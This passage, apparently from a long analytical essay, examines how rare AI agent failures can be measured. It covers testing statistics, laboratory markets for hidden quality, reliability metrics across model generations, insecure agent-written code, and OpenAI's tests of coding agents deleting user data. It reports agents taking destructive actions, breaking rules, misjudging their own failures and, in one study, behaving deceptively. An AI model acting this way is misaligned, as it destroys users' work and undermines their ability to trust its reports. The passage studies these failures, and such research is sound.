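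In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy being tested would take an average of 1,141,550 years to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. They assumed that the probability of failure for each input was constant, and noted that the problem becomes harder if it changes over time.

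Butler and Finelli also identified an exception, which may apply to AI agents, for systems that receive inputs infrequently. A flight control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot run it much faster than real life. A system that receives one input a day could be tested to the same standard in 1.32 years if each test took a tenth of a second. An office agent is more like the second system. If a task takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies can complete 300,000 tasks in about two days. But as Butler and Finelli also pointed out, somebody must decide whether each result was correct. At five minutes per result, that would take one person working full time about 14 years.

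Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and 80% power, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock called these figures optimistic because the calculations treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it is an estimate and had been falling for decades.

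The distances are much shorter for more common events. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 1.6 million miles without a crash would show that the crash rate was no worse than the reported human one. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* (Bishop, 2016), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested counting crashes for this reason, since seat belts and air bags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. The equivalent for an agent would be counting near misses, such as blocked attempts to delete a file. This works only if near misses lead to disasters at a known and stable rate. An agent that rarely attempts a forbidden deletion could still destroy data through actions it is permitted to take.

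Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem either, because frequent faults tend to appear first and the ones that remain are increasingly rare. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the cumulative testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Complaints from an agent's customers would have the same bias towards frequent faults, even if the developer dealt carefully with every complaint.

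### What a provider can learn from all its users

A provider can learn from far more tasks than a single user can. If its users run ten million tasks a day, an agent that destroys data once in 100,000 tasks does so about 100 times a day. The provider's users run 300,000 tasks in 43 minutes, which would take the single user 60 years. The provider could compare two versions of the agent within a day.

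Derek Jones made the same objection to the estimates for driverless cars, and Strigini (2025) quotes and answers him in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Jones asked why the test fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for estimating a death rate to within 20%. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow the cars on the road in large numbers, and experience from mass use comes too late for that decision. The reply applies to agents too, but less strongly, because a provider can release a new version to a few users first. A version given 1% of the traffic would complete 300,000 tasks in three days. If the fault occurs once in 100,000 tasks, there is a 95% chance that it would appear in that time, and the expected loss is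 three databases.

The provider must also recognise the failures. Suppose an automatic check catches 90% of the tasks that destroy data and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000. At ten million tasks a day, it flags 90 real failures and about 10,000 harmless tasks. If each case takes ten minutes to review, the provider would need about 210 people working eight-hour days to review them all. Relying on customers' reports is cheaper but misses failures that customers don't notice, so pooling mainly helps measure rare failures that are obvious when they happen.

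Providers can sometimes forecast a failure instead of waiting for it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query in a test produces a specified behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so a small test can be used to forecast the largest probability in a much larger set. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Testers must define the behaviour in advance, so the method cannot find a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

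*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses that gap by bounding the probability that the next task produces a new kind of failure. It builds on the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 10,000 tasks, the chance that the next task shows a new kind is about 12 in 10,000. A developer who checks an ordinary bound every day and stops testing when it looks low enough will be wrong more often than the stated confidence implies. The paper's bound remains valid however often the developer checks it, and it was tighter than simpler alternatives on records of real coding agents. Using it still requires a way to recognise failures, and it doesn't measure their severity, so a remaining chance of one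 in 100,000 could consist entirely of lost databases.

### Model updates and shared causes

Both the user's 60 years and the provider's 43 minutes assume that the agent stays the same and that tasks are independent. Strigini calls such assumptions "normally wrong" but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under ideal conditions will also fail under worse ones.

Developers often replace the model behind an agent. If they do so every two months, the user completes only about 830 tasks with each version, so even a flawless record bounds the failure rate only at one in 280. Evidence from the old version keeps some value if the new one resembles it, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. They also estimated that if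 a maker's *n* earlier products all met the required standard and the buyer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight good versions, a buyer could be 90% confident that the ninth will meet the standard, which is far too little when the concern is a failure once in 100,000 tasks.

Tasks are not independent, because millions of users share one model. Suppose an agent completes 300,000 tasks without a failure, but these consist of 3,000 situations repeated 100 times each, and the agent always acts the same way in the same situation. The record then provides only as much evidence as 3,000 independent tasks, and the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 rather than one in 100,000.

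A shared cause can also make failures arrive together. For example, a fault might appear only when a widely used website changes its format, which happens on an average of one day in 1,000, and make the agent destroy data in 1% of that day's tasks. The average failure rate would still be one in 100,000 tasks. Yet a provider running 10 million tasks a day would have a 69% chance of completing a year, or 3.65 billion tasks, without a failure. Applying the rule of three to that record would suggest a rate below one in a billion. When the website did change, the agent would destroy data 100,000 times in a day unless somebody stopped it. Pooling many users' tasks gives little protection against such a fault, because it adds more tasks to each day without adding more days of observation.

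Having a second agent check the first may also help less than expected. Both 1993 papers dispute the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs with nothing in common tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. If 1% of tasks are hard, and each of two agents has a separate 10% chance of failing on a hard task and never fails on the others, each agent fails on one task in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all tasks, both would fail on one task in a million, but here both fail on one in 10,000.

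### Wider permissions

An agent's clean record also applies only to the conditions in which it worked. When Bishop suggested that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, replied that the driverless cars would have to face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. For agents, the most important condition is often what they have permission to do. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks over two years with read-only access to a company's database. It could not have deleted anything during those tasks, so none of them are relevant when the company gives it write access.

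Even an agent that already has the permission may rarely need to use it. If one task in 50 involves changing the database, a year of 5,000 tasks includes only 100 such tasks. If none of them fails, the rule of three bounds their failure rate at 3%. Screening agents through small jobs, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, has the same weakness. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical certificates for agents, warns that its certificates rest on assumptions that audits do not test, including assumptions about how results transfer between settings.

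Reducing the damage from a failure can be easier than proving that the failure is rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also had to rely on separate safety mechanisms. A company can similarly keep a backup that the agent cannot reach, and can test in an afternoon whether it restores properly. If the backup reduces the loss from $100,000 to $2,000, the expected cost falls from $1 a task to 2 cents. To save as much through reliability alone, the agent would have to destroy data only once in five million tasks, and the company would need 15 million clean tasks, or 3,000 years, to confirm it.

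## Experiments on how buyers judge hidden quality

The economic models assume that buyers notice failures, remember who caused them and switch to other sellers. A laboratory market is a good place to test these assumptions because the experimenter sets the rules, knows the true quality of everything on sale, and can compare it with what buyers believe and choose.

### A repair market with human sellers

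Dulleck and colleagues ran such a market with 936 students, in groups of four buyers and four sellers who kept their roles for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or major, but did not know which it was. The seller posted one price for a cheap repair and another for an expensive one. If the buyer agreed to trade, the seller learned what the problem was, chose a repair and charged one of the two prices. The cheap repair cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor problems, while the expensive one cost 6 points and fixed both kinds. A repair that worked was worth 10 points to the buyer, and one that failed was worth nothing. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points. Four points were worth one euro.

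Sellers could cheat by giving the cheap repair to a buyer with a major problem, giving the expensive repair to a buyer who didn't need it, or doing the cheap repair and charging for the expensive one. Buyers saw their earnings after every round, so they always found out when a repair had failed. But a seller who gave everybody the cheap repair disappointed only the buyers with major problems, who were half of all buyers.

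The experiment tested all 16 combinations of four safeguards, each either on or off. Under liability, the software did not let sellers leave a problem unfixed. Under verifiability, sellers could charge only for the repair they had carried out. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but did not learn how those sellers had treated anyone else. With competition, buyers compared the prices of all four sellers and picked one. Otherwise, the computer paired buyers with sellers at random. The table shows half of the combinations, and its last column gives the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers together obtained.

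| Safeguards | Buyers who traded | Major problems left unfixed | Gains from trade obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 84% |
| Liability, reputation and competition | 98% | impossible | 96% |

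Liability had the largest effect. Standard theory predicts that verifiability should work just as well, because sellers can win buyers' trust by setting prices that earn them the same profit on either repair, so they have no reason to choose the wrong one. In practice, only about 4% of the posted prices met this condition, and verifiability alone brought no improvement. Activity logs for AI agents could have the same weakness. A log can prove that the agent ran the tests it billed for, but a customer who cannot judge which tests the program needed is in the same position as the buyers in this market.

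Reputation and competition, the two forces behind the optimistic view of agents, mainly changed how much people traded and what they paid. When buyers could recognise sellers, they traded more often, and sellers overcharged them in 62% of the relevant cases instead of 88%. But sellers left just as many major problems unfixed. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may have made buyers too trusting. Competition cut the average price paid from 7.1 to 5.4 points without improving the repairs. In most of the markets without liability, buyers would have earned more by never trading.

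Buyers reacted to the failures they experienced. In the markets without liability, reputation or competition, 57% of buyers traded again in the round after a successful repair, but only 32% did so after a failed one. In an anonymous market, refusing to trade punishes sellers in general, so it has little effect on the seller at fault. Even when buyers could recognise sellers, they had little evidence for judging them, since a randomly paired buyer met each seller about four times and had a major problem in about two of those meetings.

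Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran had earlier run two experiments in which buyers detected every case of cheating. Their markets had the same structure as the one without liability or verifiability, except that every buyer needed high quality. Reputation improved these markets a great deal. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the difference in detection may be one reason reputation had a weaker effect in their own experiment. Huck and his co-authors also found that it made no difference whether buyers knew a seller's whole history or only their own dealings with that seller. So sharing information among customers may add little when each customer notices every failure, but this finding does not cover failures that most customers never encounter.

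In the liability condition, the software made insufficient repairs impossible, which no court can do. Real liability requires somebody to notice the harm and prove it. If an AI agent enters a wrong figure and nobody checks it, nobody will sue. Dulleck and colleagues point out that even a patient who knows a treatment has failed may be unable to show a judge that the pain is still there. The experiment therefore measures how much a market gains when insufficient service disappears, but does not show how far lawsuits would reduce it. Buyers also paid more under liability, and when sellers had to compete as well, they earned about 1.2 points a round, less than the 1.6 they would have had from staying out. Real sellers in that position would eventually leave or raise their prices.

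### Language models as sellers

In the repair market with no safeguards, 27% of sellers gave the right repair in all 16 rounds, although cheating would have paid better. It is not obvious that software sellers would do the same.

Alexander Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested this in similar one-shot markets, with language models replacing some of the people. Markets with only people were generally more efficient than those with a language model as the expert, partly because human experts cared about their customers and customers trusted them more. But the models earned more than human experts did, at the customers' expense, which would give a business a reason to use them.

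The result changed when human experts could hand the decision to a model and choose the goal it would pursue. Many chose a goal that took account of the customer's interests as well as their own. These markets did better than the purely human ones, but only when customers could see which goal the expert had chosen. A human expert cannot prove good intentions, but a customer or an auditor could in principle inspect a written instruction to a model. This helps against a seller who would cheat on purpose, but not when an agent with the right goal makes a mistake. Reputation played no role in these markets because each lasted for a single transaction.

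### Choosing among ten AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) recruited 330 people online to act as buyers. Each participant made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, and a wrong one earned nothing.

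Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. (One sentence in the paper gives 15% as the poor systems' error rate, but the payoffs show that it is their success rate.) Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the poor ones, as if those had done well on a test and then failed in use. Another group of 30 people, who faced nine poor systems out of ten, had enough information to identify the good one with certainty.

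Earlier studies suggest that people get 50% to 60% of such questions right on their own. The next table compares this with the expected result of choosing a system at random, and gives the effect of showing the accuracy scores.

| Poor systems | Correct, picking any system at random | Correct, picking among systems with a high score | Extra coins per ten decisions from showing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
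| 3 of 10 | 67.5% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 of 10 | 22.5% | 34% | 8 (not significant) |

People who saw only names should therefore have delegated nearly everything when three systems were poor and nothing when nine were. They did delegate less as the number of poor systems rose, but the drop was much too small. Across the groups with and without scores, participants delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were.

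Participants' beliefs were just as slow to change. They learned after each decision whether the answer was right, and the experimenters asked them several times how many of the ten systems they thought were poor. People who faced three poor systems guessed too high, people who faced six or nine guessed too low, and the guesses did not improve significantly over the 30 rounds. Yet the evidence was strong, since ten delegated decisions would produce about seven correct answers in the best market and about two in the worst. One obstacle was that participants learned about the AI systems only by using them, so anyone who stopped delegating early got no further evidence.

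The scores helped people pick better systems but did not change how often they delegated. Without scores, the group that faced six poor systems earned 39 fewer coins per ten decisions than the group that faced three. With scores, the group that faced six earned only 14 fewer coins than the group that faced three without scores. Erlei and colleagues describe the scores as almost offsetting the doubling of poor systems. That is a little generous, but the scores did recover most of the loss, even though they were crude and partly misleading. In the worst market, three of the four systems with high scores were poor, so it was still best to avoid all of them.

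Participants who had full information and could identify a system that was right 90% of the time still used it for only 58% of their decisions. This cost them 147 coins on average, or nearly five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as reasons, but the experiment did not test them. Even a certificate that is perfectly accurate and fully understood may therefore bring a seller less business than the system's quality deserves.

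The study has a large gap as evidence about real agents because the computer replaced the ten systems after every round, so participants couldn't stay with a system that had done well or avoid one that had failed. They had to judge the market as a whole, which is much harder than judging one supplier. If they could have tried a system three times and kept it only if it was right at least twice, they would have kept 97% of the good systems and rejected 94% of the poor ones. Reputation disciplines sellers in Klein and Leffler's model, but this design rules it out, so the experiment can't be counted against the model. No real sellers took part either, so no one could respond to the labels by raising prices, improving a system or tuning it to score well.

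### Advice without an answer key

Participants in that study found out whether each answer was right. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) examined what happens when users don't find out, as with a silent failure. In its experiment, 1,263 online participants estimated the number of dots in an image. Each image had between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the minute allowed. After a first guess, participants saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. They did this 16 times, with a new image each time, and accurate guesses earned up to 15 cents.

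The algorithm always underestimated the number of dots because it counted those in three small areas at the edge of the image and scaled up the result, while the dots were denser in the middle. In the basic version of the experiment, participants knew nothing about the method and never learned the right answer. In all 16 rounds, their revised guesses were closer to the algorithm's estimate than their first guesses were, and they showed no sign of learning to correct for the error. Biermann and colleagues concluded that algorithmic advice can be a credence good, since people could not judge its quality even after using it repeatedly.

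They argued that participants could have noticed the problem by comparing the algorithm's estimates with their own first guesses, but this was a weaker check than it sounds. A person who guesses 2,000 and sees the algorithm answer 1,200 knows that at least one number is wrong, but not which, and can reasonably trust the algorithm on a counting task. By the second round, the algorithm had also influenced the first guesses themselves, which clustered just above its previous estimate. Similarly, a manager who reads an agent's sales forecasts every week could gradually lose an independent sense of what a plausible forecast looks like.

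Two remedies had different effects. Some participants saw which areas the algorithm had sampled and read how it scaled up the count, which was enough to work out that it guessed too low. They followed it less, but their own answers did not improve. Others saw the true number of dots after each round. They also followed the algorithm less, and their answers did improve, though perhaps not because they judged the algorithm more accurately. People are good at seeing that one image has about twice as many dots as another, so the true count from the previous round gave them a starting point for the next guess. Participants who received both remedies did no better than those who received neither.

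The claim about credence goods has become weaker since 2022. Biermann's dissertation, *Of Discussions, Beliefs, and Algorithms* (2024), contains a revised version of the study that drops "credence good" from the title and moves that analysis to an appendix because such results depend heavily on the task and setting. The revision also softens the finding that the explanation made people's answers worse, because much of the effect disappears without a few extremely low guesses. In the next revision, *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) warn against reading much into how closely people followed the advice in absolute terms.

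The revised versions also report a more encouraging test with another 302 people. The dots were spread evenly in every second round, which made the same algorithm accurate. Participants received both the explanation and the correct answers, and they relied on the algorithm more in the rounds where it worked well. Its poor advice in the other rounds did not put them off using it when it was accurate. People can apparently learn where an algorithm is reliable if somebody shows them the right answer every time.

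### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also misjudge a tool they use for real work, even when they see all of the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

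Beforehand, they expected the tools to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that the tools had reduced it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

This is a mild form of the attribution problem from the first section. A programmer can see that a task took two hours, but not how long it would have taken without the tool. Waiting for the AI and correcting its work may also feel less tiring than writing code, and so seem quicker. The trial measured time, not reliability, but the two are related because repairing the tool's mistakes takes time. If skilled users can be wrong about whether a tool speeds up or slows down work they do every day, a subscription renewal is weak evidence that the tool helps.

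The slowdown is out of date. METR repeated the experiment with more programmers and newer tools, and described the results in February 2026 in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR did not trust these figures, because some programmers declined to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. These omissions probably make the tools look less useful than they are. The follow-up does not overturn the earlier finding that programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed, but that finding comes from only 16 people using tools that are now old.

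### Rare events in decisions from experience

The experiments described so far involved frequent failures. The best-known research on how people treat rare failures comes from psychology and compares two ways of learning about a risk. In a decision from description, a person reads the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In a decision from experience, the person has to learn them by trying the options, as the user of an agent does.

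*Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the probabilities in a gamble with people who learned about them by sampling outcomes. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the people who read the probabilities, 36% chose the gamble. The others could press two buttons to see sample outcomes as often as they liked before making one choice that counted, and 72% of them chose the gamble. They acted as if the large loss were less likely than it was, which psychologists call underweighting of rare events. People who read about a rare event tend to give it too much weight instead.

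Small samples explain part of this result without any bias. The typical participant pressed the buttons only about 15 times in total. Anyone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss, and it is natural to prefer an option that has produced no losses so far. Hertwig and colleagues also found that people gave more weight to the outcomes they had seen most recently, which usually do not include the rare outcome.

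Craig Fox and Liat Hadar (2006) objected that the small samples were enough to explain the result. In their reanalysis, people were fairly accurate in judging the frequencies they had seen, and then chose much as they would have if they had read those frequencies. On this account, many people had not seen the rare event, and nobody was underweighting it. A later review of many such experiments by Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig (2018) found that small samples were the main cause of the gap between choices from experience and choices from description, but that some of the gap remained without them. The gap averaged about ten percentage points and was larger when one of the options was safe.

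The dispute affects which remedy to choose. If missing experience is the whole problem, a published failure rate based on all of an agent's users should largely solve it. If people also discount rare events they have seen, a customer who once lost a file may return to old habits after a few months without a loss, and will need protection that does not depend on memory, such as an automatic backup. A published rate could also make users too cautious, since people tend to exaggerate small risks they read about. For the agent that destroys data once in 100,000 tasks, missing experience is by far the larger problem, because most of its users never see a loss.

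None of these experiments studied anything close to such a failure. The poor AI systems were wrong 85% of the time, sellers in the repair market left about half of the major problems unfixed, and the dot-counting algorithm erred in every round of its basic version. The rarest outcome that Hertwig and colleagues used had a probability of 2.5%. A bad decision in the laboratory markets cost between a few cents and a few euros, and it never harmed anyone outside the market. Larger stakes would be expensive, and rarer failures would usually not occur during the experiment. The participants who chose among ten AI systems made 9,900 decisions in total. Even if they had delegated every one, a failure with a rate of one in 100,000 would have had about a 9% chance of occurring at all.

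## Tests of whether visible and hidden qualities improve together

How developers respond to buyers cannot be learned from experiments on buyers alone. If competition makes developers fix only what customers see, each new generation of agents should complete more tasks, but the qualities customers rarely observe should improve more slowly. Researchers can test this prediction by running the same task many times, reading the full record of what the agent did, or attacking the code it wrote, which few customers do.

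The comparison cannot prove much about causes. Hidden qualities could improve even if nobody rewarded them, because a more capable model may make fewer mistakes of every kind, or they could lag because they are harder to improve, regardless of what customers want. But the simple form of the prediction is easy to test, and the results are mixed.

### Fifteen models on two sets of tasks

Rabanser and colleagues, whose safety score appeared earlier, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two existing sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA questions they used require an agent to browse the web, open files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated airline. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues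 used only the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions, gave the agent's tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. They used another model, GPT-4o, to judge from the records whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious each violation was. From the results they calculated twelve metrics in four groups: consistency (whether the agent does the same thing each time), robustness (whether it copes with disruptions), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety.

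Outcome consistency is the simplest of the twelve. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, the task scores

(2*p* − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails at something is at least predictable. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. One always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100, so its user can learn to keep the other 40 away from it, and it scores 1. The other completes every task three times out of five and scores 0.04.

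Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 in the corrected figures on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. *New Paper*, the blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan that announced the study, gave a range of 30% to 75%. That range is out of date because it came from an earlier version of the calculation, which scored any task with mixed results as zero.

The safety score is not part of the overall reliability score. It is 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe its violations are on average, counting only the worst violation in each task. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.98.

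### Which qualities improved

Over the 24 months, accuracy (the share of tasks completed correctly) rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. This appears to fit the prediction, but results differed greatly between the metrics that make up the overall score.

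The table below averages the tracker's figures for its least and most accurate agents, leaving out the four in between. The last column shows how much closer the more accurate group is to a perfect score. For example, going from 80% to 90% would halve the gap.

| Measure | Six agents with accuracy below 50% | Five agents with accuracy above 70% | Reduction in shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 35.5% | 76.8% | 64% |
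| Overall reliability | 0.74 | 0.85 | 43% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.81 | 37% |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.85 | 0.89 | 25% |
| Calibration | 0.57 | 0.86 | 67% |
| Telling its successes from its failures | 0.59 | 0.67 | 19% |
| Tasks without a violation | 0.86 | 0.97 | 77% |
| Mildness of violations | 0.53 | 0.61 | 17% |

The accurate agents broke rules in about 3% of tasks and the others in about 14%, a larger proportional difference than in their failure rates. The accurate agents were also much better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched their actual success rate more closely. The groups differ in accuracy rather than age, but Rabanser and colleagues report that recent models also break fewer rules and are better calibrated. An airline's customer would rarely notice that the agent skipped an identity check, and few users ask an agent how confident it is and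 record how often it is right. These improvements count against the claim that only visible qualities get better.

Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained their models for calibration and safety, but they cannot confirm this because the companies keep their training methods secret. Customer pressure could still be part of the explanation. The airline buys the service agent, and it can read the records and test the agent against its own rules before signing a contract. Its technical staff may therefore see qualities that the traveller cannot.

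The slowest improvements were in the qualities that matter more for hidden failures. When the more accurate agents broke a rule, the violation was only slightly less severe on average. They were also only slightly better at telling their successes from their failures, as measured by the probability that an agent reports more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. An agent that guessed would score 0.5.

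An agent can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gets 80 reports out of 100 right and claims 80% confidence in each, it is perfectly calibrated, but a manager still has to check all 100 to find the 20 bad ones. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse at recognising their own failures than older ones. On τ-bench, discarding the agent's least confident answers hardly helped, except with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Most agents therefore do not recognise their silent failures and cannot warn users of them.

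The slow rise in consistency is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because an agent that goes from always failing a task to always completing it usually passes through a stage where it sometimes succeeds, which lowers its consistency. The least accurate agent on the tracker completes 16.7% of its tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 of an agent that completes 79.1%. The first agent is consistent mostly because it keeps failing and the second mostly because it keeps succeeding, which would certainly matter to a customer. Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them, which is useful for research but means they don't measure this difference.

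They also acknowledge in their blog post that reliability, though improving more slowly than accuracy, is not necessarily improving slowly in absolute terms. If it continued to rise in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years. They do not expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They do not think agents will soon be accurate enough to make reliability irrelevant, either. They estimate that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before users could ignore how it fails.

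Even the encouraging result on rule-breaking covers only fairly common violations. If an agent completed all 130 τ-bench runs without a violation, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its violation rate at about 2.3%. The true bound is higher because the runs repeat 26 tasks, and it would be about 11% if the agent always behaved the same way on the same task. GPT-4o may also have missed some violations, and any type it consistently missed would affect every agent's score.

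Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation for every model. Passengers will probably complain if they pay $100 too much, but they have little reason to if they receive $100 too much. An airline that relied on complaints to improve its agent would therefore hear mainly about overcharges.

### Working code and secure code

Security is a less encouraging case. In vibe coding, a person describes a program to an agent and accepts the result after reading little or none of the code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (December 2025), a benchmark study, distinguished working code from secure code and found that more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote contained an exploitable vulnerability.

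The agent's output therefore has a credence attribute, like the hidden security hole in the web shop's login page. Asking the agent for secure code may not help, because the study found current attempts to fix the problem through prompting inadequate. The study recommends mandatory security reviews, which are a form of certification.

The 70% figure comes from a benchmark that is meant to be difficult, so it probably overstates the share of vulnerable programs among everything that agents write. Security tests can also understate the share, because they can miss vulnerabilities that their designers did not think of. The figure describes agents at only one time, so it does not show whether security, though low, is improving more slowly than function.

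A test of whether visible and hidden qualities improve together would have to score them separately over several generations of agents. Suppose an old agent produces 40 working programs in 100 attempts and a new one produces 80, and 70% of each agent's working programs are vulnerable. The number of secure working programs doubles from 12 to 24, which a developer could honestly advertise as progress. But the number of vulnerable programs that customers put into use also doubles, from 28 to 56. The share of working programs that are vulnerable stays at 70%, and that share is the better measure of whether security has improved along with functionality.

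Competition can even favour the less secure agent. Suppose one agent produces 60 working programs, of which 70% are vulnerable, and its rival produces 80, of which 80% are vulnerable. Customers who choose by whether the programs work will prefer the rival, although it gives them fewer secure programs (16 instead of 18) and more vulnerable ones (64 instead of 42).

### Training agents not to destroy data

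Developers can work on a hidden quality before customers demand it. OpenAI, for example, has worked on one of the most important failures here, the destruction of users' data by coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes a coding model and its safety tests, warns that even a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can lead an agent to delete important data. OpenAI had observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered changes the user had made during the task.

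To correct this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting changes, and rewarded the model for leaving those changes alone. It also wrote a new test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month later, gives scores for three successive models and adds a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long series of steps without damaging the user's work. Higher scores are better.

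| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Long tasks, user's work preserved | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Long tasks, own changes perfectly undone | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

GPT-5.3-Codex halved its predecessor's shortfall on the first test but did worse on the harder one. Training against one form of data loss evidently did not protect against a closely related form. A developer who had only the first test would have seen only steady progress. Christiano and Karnofsky worried about this pattern, but the evidence covers only three models, and OpenAI does not report how many cases each test contained.

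For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI trained the model on the harder situation too, and the score for preserving the user's work rose to 0.53. So a developer can improve a quality that customers rarely observe, provided that someone has worked out how to measure it. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so the scores are not failure rates in ordinary use, and they cannot establish what happens outside the tests. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) recounts user reports from July 2026 that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files and databases.

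OpenAI has a more realistic method for some behaviours. Before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the last reply again, and labelled the results automatically. By this estimate, the share of replies that violate its harassment policy fell from 5.6 to 4.7 in 10,000. OpenAI used the same method to look for deceptive behaviour that users might never notice. The method can measure much rarer behaviour than 130 test runs can, but it is harder to apply to agents because the developer would also have to recreate the files, programs and websites the original agent used.

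### When apparent success misleads

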